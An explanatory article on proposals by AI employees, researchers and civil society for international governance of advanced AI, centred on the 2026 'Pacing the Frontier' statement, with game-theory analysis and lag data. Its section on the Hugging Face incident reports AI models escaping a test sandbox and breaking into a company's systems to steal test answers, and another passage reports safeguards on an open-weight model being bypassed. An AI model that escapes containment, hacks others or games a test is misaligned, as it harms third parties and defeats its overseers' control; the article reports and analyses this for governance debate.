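# Proposals from employees, researchers and civil society for international governance of advanced AI

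## What the proposals are and what prompted them

International governance of advanced AI is the attempt to bring the most capable AI systems under rules shared by several states. States pursue it at the United Nations and elsewhere, and since 2025 employees of AI companies, university researchers and campaign groups have also proposed what states should agree on. One of their statements has more than 130,000 signatures. The most modest proposal is a single sentence in which company employees ask the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. The most far-reaching is a draft treaty, with numerical limits and inspections, that would halt work toward AI that outperforms humans at every mental task.

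### What counts as a non-state proposal

A non-state proposal is a plan for international action written by people who speak for neither a government nor a company. Most of the texts clearly fit this definition, though some are harder to place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for states to sign.

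Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee statement making a one-sentence request to the US government, alongside more than a thousand employees of competing companies. The organisers note that signatories' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views, but a chief executive who signs with his title lends the text some of his company's weight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within a day of publication, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies, in messages that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

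There is also evidence of independence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. The signatories also disagree more openly than a company position would allow. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. On balance, the statement is a non-state proposal, though a less independent one than a list of employees' names suggests. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic are corporate positions and fall outside the definition.

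A think tank that advises one government represents only itself, so whether its advice counts as a non-state proposal for international governance depends on the content. Advice to license AI developers at home is domestic policy. Advice to race ahead while slowing one's opponents, which Scher and colleagues list among the alternatives to their own approach, is a strategy against other states and proposes nothing for them to agree on. Advice to negotiate a shared limit with China would count, even if nobody outside Washington read it. *Pacing the Frontier* is addressed only to the US government, but it counts because its signatories want that government to support an international effort.

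Work by a UN-appointed scientific panel does not count as a non-state proposal, because the panel's members report to the organisation of states that appointed them, though they may well be academics with no government post. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva is also excluded because the UN convened it, although companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, as UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* describes. A letter to the UN from more than thirty people at think tanks, universities and civil society organisations does count. It asked for an emergency session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. One complaint in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, which announced the letter, is that the UN's own scientific panel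 would need a year to produce its first findings, and AI would advance by several generations in that time.

### Terms that recur in the proposals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models are improving quickly. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark note that the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a successor could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

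Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and to speed up the development of superintelligence, because an AGI could do AI research itself.

That last step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do further research. The term has a loose and a strict sense, and mixing them causes much confusion. In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree and has already begun, since AI now does part of the research. Anthropic uses the strict sense, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened.

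Compute is the amount of computing work used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations. The word can also mean the chips that do this work. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a frontier developer needs thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues see this expense as useful because a government can find and count scarce, specialised hardware, but can't track an idea for a better algorithm in the same way.

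An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on controlling a handful of companies. According to Axios, open-weight models from China are catching up with the leading American ones and pushing advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control.

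### The expectation that AI research will soon be automated

The proposals of 2026 rest heavily on a forecast that AI research could soon be automated. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* repeated the company's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an "intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a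 few days.

The companies have published internal data in support. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

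Humans have kept an advantage in judging what to try next in research, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whose next step was better. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer one did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's data are similarly mixed. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day, yet more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

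All of these figures come from companies that sell the tools, and most measure activity rather than scientific progress, which is harder to measure. They are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that AI will soon do the research alone. The difference may matter less for international governance than it seems, because a developer that works several times faster leaves legislators and negotiators less time to respond, even if humans still choose the experiments.

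Speed would be less of a concern if developers could count on their systems to behave as intended. Misalignment occurs when a system's goals or behaviour diverge from its developers' intentions, sometimes in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy. Anthropic describes one future in which the rare misalignment of present models compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It describes another in which well-aligned models solve the problem themselves, and says it is least certain about this part of its forecast. In an interview for Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the AI researcher David Krueger called it "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that is not clearly aligned.

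### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using an isolated environment without direct internet access. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the safeguards it applies to public products. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research prototype. Trying to do well on the test, they found a way out of the environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test solutions, so they broke into its systems and took the solutions.

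Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it on its own. Nolan recounts that it had already reported the matter to law enforcement when OpenAI connected the activity to its internal testing days later. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the event on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said that its own security team had noticed anomalous activity and that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A week later it added that it had deactivated the prototype and had never intended to release it. It had also found a small number of cases in which models had entered accounts on other online services, but nothing else of comparable severity.

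Over the following weeks, Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the break-in (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models they were testing before release had hacked real systems.

The incident is limited evidence for the gravest fears about AI. OpenAI had given the models an attack task with the usual safeguards off, and its account gives no sign that they were pursuing anything beyond a solution to the test. The failure of containment is much more troubling. The models got out of an environment that one of the world's leading developers had built to hold them, and an outside company knew about the consequences for several days before OpenAI traced the cause. Any plan to supervise AI development through companies' reports about themselves has to account for that delay.

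Several groups had been demanding international action since 2025, before the incident. Anthropic had also argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July, Altman, until then a leading proponent of acceleration, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reports, and OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The employees' statement appeared on 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure, but does not mention the break-in. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

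### Earlier letters and the main proposals since 2025

Earlier appeals went mostly to companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter, which drew more than 31,000 signatures, called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not quickly arrange a pause themselves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), published that November, was a first attempt at treaty language and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They addressed all four of their demands to companies: no agreements that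 forbid criticism over risks, an anonymous channel for raising concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They asked nothing of states, so the letter is not a non-state proposal as defined above. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, whereas the signatories of 2026 include a chief executive and several chief scientists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter by name, later co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for a slowdown.

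Since 2025 the requests have gone to states. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its press release names three organisers, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel Peace laureates issued a "Rome Declaration" on AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Treaty text is rare, and its drafters present it modestly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the institute's draft one example of a possible agreement. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters "are not policymakers" and are not well versed in international law.

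| Date | Author | Request | Treaty text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Berkeley centre (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | International agreement by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that must never occur | No |
| Late 2025 | Future of Life Institute (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | Prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No |
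| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, MIRI | Halt to progress toward superintelligence, under a coalition that the United States and China lead | Yes, a full draft |
| Undated | Website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Ban on building superintelligence | Yes, an illustrative draft |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo and co-authors (*AI 2040: Plan A*) | Verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China | No |
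| 16 July 2026 | Assembly of Nobel Peace laureates (*Rome Declaration*) | Treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations | No |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies (*Pacing the Frontier*) | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development | No |

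## The argument that no company or country can slow down alone

Nearly all the proposals rest on the same argument. AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Slowing down would give people more time, but rivals would overtake any company or country that slowed down alone. If everyone slowed down together, nobody would fall behind. The tools for arranging this do not exist, so states should create them.

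*Pacing the Frontier* makes the argument in this form in the two paragraphs before its request, and longer proposals build on it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Scher and colleagues made verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties do not trust each other.

### Capabilities and control

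Some AI lab employees say that control is already falling behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes wrote, in a comment that thezvi reproduced, that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

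Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* presents two unattributed objections to a pause. The first is that the case for pausing rests on assumptions that real systems have already disproved. The second is that a pause would weaken defences against misuse, because defenders need practice with the technology. The first objection is hard to accept after a summer in which models under test broke into real companies. Those break-ins don't prove that AI progress will get out of control, but the case for pausing depends only on a serious risk that it will.

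The point about defenders is stronger, but a case from 2026 partly answers it. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A developer can therefore let defenders practise on a model while holding back general release. Slowing the development of new models, however, would also deny defenders and safety researchers better tools.

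People also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2040*, believes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that even if AI speeds up safety research, developers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. But one commenter whom thezvi quotes, who used to think slowing down was pointless, now thinks six extra months might be decisive because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster.

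### Two kinds of race

Axios calls the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance game, in which cooperation is much easier. To see the difference, suppose two parties, A and B, each choose to slow or to race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, counting profit, power and safety together. B's outcomes mirror A's.

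| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (assurance game) | 1 |

Suppose that if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Proof that B is slowing would not change A's mind, because A gets its highest payoff by racing while B slows.

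Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because an AI that escapes control would also harm whoever built it. A's best choice is then to do whatever B does. If A believes that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. More generally, if racing alone is worth *T*, and *T* is below 3, slowing is better when *p* exceeds 1/(4 − *T*). A therefore needs less trust in B the more danger it sees in winning the race. It must be two-thirds sure that B will slow if *T* is 2.5, but only one-third sure if *T* is 1.

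Verification matters in the assurance game because it can raise *p*, each party's confidence that the other will slow down. Two parties that would both prefer to slow down may race only because each suspects the other will race. Inspections that reassure both can be enough to get them to slow down, even without penalties.

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections need to be backed by penalties. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a party that races alone, and the penalty reduces its payoff by *F*. The average payoff from racing alone is then 4 − *dF*, which is less than 3 only if *dF* is greater than 1. If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty has to be greater than 2. A large enough penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where trust begins to matter. The penalty could be that the other side starts racing again. If that reduced the cheat's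 payoff from 4 to 1, a detection rate above one in three would be enough. But the threat works only if the other side discovers the cheating while it can still catch up.

What the parties believe about the danger largely determines which game they are in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, expects all nations to lose together in an international race to the bottom, which describes an assurance game. A company that thinks the danger is small, or whose investors would reward it for a lead, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern about a commercial race to the bottom has not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between independent monitoring of Anthropic and banking supervision, because bank regulators are effective only when backed by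 serious government penalties.

A government can impose such penalties on the companies in its territory. No authority can impose them on the United States and China, so any penalty has to come from other states, for example through trade restrictions or a return to racing. A prisoner's dilemma between companies is therefore easier to fix than one between great powers.

### What happens to a developer that slows alone

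Anthropic, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026), has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. The obvious objection is that a leader can give up some of its lead and still be ahead, and that followers who learn from the leader might slow down too. Governments may also have more freedom to slow down than talk of a race suggests. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Washington sees a general technology race with China and not yet a struggle for survival, which leaves room for public pressure to slow AI down.

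In a recent test of one-sided restraint, Anthropic decided to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

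Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland about when danger arrives, so both could be right. But if the delay hardly slows progress, it probably doesn't weaken Anthropic's position much either. The episode therefore can't show whether rivals would overtake a company that really slowed down.

Lifland's other estimates suggest that how a developer slows down matters more than the nominal length of the delay. If a developer waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about 2 weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. Waiting 60 to 90 days for every incremental improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay these milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these figures come from a model of AI progress, and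 Lifland stresses that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. They cover how much a given restriction delays AI, but not whether rivals would exploit it.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models gives a rough idea of how closely followers trail the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI lists several such comparisons of its own in *Open-weight models*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the one on cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

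| Source | Comparison | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best model (GLM-5.3, Chinese) | 6–7 months |
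| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The results vary with the test and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The gap is larger on private benchmarks, which suggests that public ones overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

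More fundamentally, all of these measurements were made while the leaders were moving fast, so they do not show how fast the followers would go if the leaders stopped. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), Chinese developers have stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Copying a leader's outputs helps a developer catch up much more than it helps it get ahead. In November the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three routes, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

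Cybersecurity offers a case of a follower catching up. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's scores also put the models close together, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a useful but temporary head start. Zhipu caught up with April's frontier but did not take the lead, because the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Since Anthropic restricted only release and kept developing new models, the case shows how quickly a capability spreads, but much less about what a developer would lose by halting development.

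Computing power points to a larger American lead. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it probably uses. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Construction now under way would raise that to about 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

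One site is a poor measure of a country's compute, since developers can use several data centres and rent chips abroad. National figures still show a wide gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and smuggled chips may make up a third of the Chinese total. Yet Chinese models trail by only months, so a sevenfold advantage in compute has not produced a proportionate lead. The advantage could matter more once AI does most AI research, because a country with more chips could then run more automated researchers.

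The evidence that anyone who slows down alone will be overtaken is stronger for companies than for countries. American developers are so close together that one of them would probably lose its place if it stopped all research for half a year. The United States has a longer lead, perhaps 6 to 12 months by Amodei's figures. That lead would be valuable if half a year of safety work could be decisive, but far too short if Lifland is right that the work needs many years. The strength of the case for an international agreement therefore depends heavily on how hard AI is to control.

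### The missing tools

The claim that the world lacks the tools to slow down is only partly true. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies pace frontier development with essentially no further preparation. Companies would have trouble doing this by themselves because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, as one signatory, Geoff Penington, points out in thezvi's collection of comments. But a US government order would bind only American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the US government lacks even basic information about how Chinese developers use their compute. The claim does hold for an international slowdown, which would need verification methods that the world lacks.

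Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first is sensible in an assurance game, because visible restraint makes China more confident that the United States will slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma it lets China gain ground for as long as the pause lasts.

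Some opponents object to the tools themselves and see "international tyranny" in any groundwork for a global agreement. thezvi replies that the employees ask only for preparation, and that the tools would be much worse if governments had to improvise them in a crisis. This is a good reason to start early, but it does not fully answer the objection, since a government that can control AI development may use the same tools for other purposes.

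Proposals also differ on whether states should be in charge. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments, set the pace. The assembly's decision might have more legitimacy than one made by Washington or Beijing, but states would still need to inspect data centres and punish violations. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, thinks a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with and would persuade other countries to join.

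## A request for the means to slow down

The employees who signed the two-paragraph *Pacing the Frontier* make one request, that Washington support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They want work on these tools to start now, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### What the sentence asks for

The request to support an effort and develop tools requires little of a government, which could do both without leading the effort, paying for most of it or ever using the tools. Making the effort international requires more, because it rules out a programme that only prepares the United States to restrain its own companies. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could already restrain them.

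It is less clear what the tools would pace. "Automated AI development" could mean only the research that AI systems carry out with little human involvement, in which case a limit would not apply to a huge training run that people designed and supervised. It could also mean all frontier development, since AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing whether automated research is "the right or only thing" for the government to prepare to pace. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, also signed, but commented that the idea of pacing the frontier needs much more clarity.

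The signatories want the effort to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had intervened in several releases. Nolan reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But supervising releases is a weak basis for controlling the pace of research, because a company can use a model to do research for months before releasing it. The more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in a comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where outsiders can't examine them.

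### Having the option and using it

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, made the fullest case for this position in her comment. She thinks that pacing may never be necessary and that a badly designed version could do more harm than good, but that nobody can invent a safe version in the middle of a crisis. Using the tools would be a separate decision, and she would want rigorous evidence and broad international consensus first.

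The request follows the logic of insurance. Suppose the world will need to slow AI down with probability *q*, having the tools ready would then be worth *B* more than improvising, and building them costs *C*. Preparing makes sense if *qB* is greater than *C*. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of needing a slowdown should still sign if having the tools ready would be worth more than ten times their cost. People with very different views of the danger can therefore support the same request.

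The tools could also do damage if a government used them too early or for its own ends. If that happens with probability *m* and causes harm *H*, preparing makes sense only if *qB* is greater than *C* + *mH*. Some signatories take this risk seriously. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote that many plans for a slowdown concentrate power, and wants mechanisms that leave no single actor in control of the future. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposes regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain, and is wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

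Building the tools would also impose some obligations before anyone used them. Inspectors would have to test their methods on working data centres, and governments would need to know the normal pace of research to notice a dangerous acceleration. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with more domestic transparency about frontier training, the use of models inside companies and the pace of progress. Such reporting is far less burdensome than a slowdown, but companies would have to do it even if no slowdown followed.

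### Pacing and pausing

Unlike a pause, which stops development for a time, pacing can mean setting almost any speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and suggests a definition. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff toward safety research or putting existing AI to use. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

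Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote instead that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". The wording of the request fits both such a ban and IFP's managed acceleration, so a government that agreed to prepare for pacing would not have settled whether it was preparing to redirect research or to end it.

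### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of its launch, and 1,224 a day later. Clark, who signed it, gives a later figure of about 1,337 in his newsletter. Most of the signatories had therefore signed before the public saw the text.

The senior signatories matter more than the total number because they direct the research in question. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) also names Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, formerly of OpenAI. Not all of them have their employers' support. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark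 Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

At launch, Anthropic's staff supplied 533 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62, while all other employers together accounted for 18. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing, and few if any of the 18 can have come from Chinese developers. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in both China and the United States saw that everyone else wanted to slow down too. The list provides some evidence of what American researchers want, but almost none of what Chinese researchers want.

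For each company, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the tally.

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google or DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

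These percentages are rough. LinkedIn misses employees without a profile and can include people who have left without updating theirs. If it overstated Anthropic's staff by a quarter, the company's true share would be about 12%. The Google figure is less reliable because its total of 10,219 employees presumably covers only DeepMind (Google has well over 100,000), while the signatures include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. If a third of the 199 signatories worked outside DeepMind, the laboratory's share would be 1.3%. The share for Google as a whole is below 0.2%. Trask also counted signatures by searching the site's text for company names, which may have inflated the counts because some signatories mention companies in their comments.

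Only a very large error would erase Anthropic's threefold lead over OpenAI, but the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind is less certain. None of the figures measures opposition, since employees who did not sign may have missed the statement, disliked its wording or feared the consequences. At launch, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some staff did not want to be publicly associated with the statement. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. The shares cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, so they are a poor measure of opinion among researchers.

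### How far the signatories disagree

Seventy people, about 6% of the signatories, had left a comment by the end of the first day. People with strong views are probably more likely to comment, so the comments show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view was.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic differ widely on how urgent a slowdown is. Leo Gao of OpenAI sees "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI that builds better AI sets off something like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and thinks survival depends on slowing down together. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet, but expects it could become so within a couple of years. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a deliberate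 slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

They also disagree about whether slowing down is safe. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but Danny Sawyer warned that pacing could do more harm than good. Grace Atwood of Anthropic thinks slowing down would direct more research toward safety without reducing the pace of research.

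The disagreement that matters most for any plan is about who should act. Schulman values the statement mainly because it creates common knowledge: each signatory now knows that the others see a possible need to coordinate, and knows that the others know this too. He would like the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Fellow signatory Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too great for voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. Achiam hopes that the tools of governance "will not be expansive or excessive". One anonymous OpenAI employee wants an effort that is not tied to any country, while Praneet Rathi of Anthropic sees a crucial role for the US government in running it.

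Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Gao and Moore could both accept a slowdown that bound every major developer. They might well disagree if China refused to join, and the statement does not indicate what its signatories would want in that case.

### The argument over candour

Nate Soares of MIRI, which drafted the treaty against superintelligence, published a clause-by-clause criticism of the statement. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and was glad it existed, but thought it still played down the danger. Mowshowitz, who considers the statement the most important open letter in years, reproduced the criticism and replied to it.

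Soares first criticises the opening sentence, in which the signatories say that AI could bring a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He says some experts give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a joint statement that began with the bridge's benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz agrees that the opening sentence is the weakest in the text.

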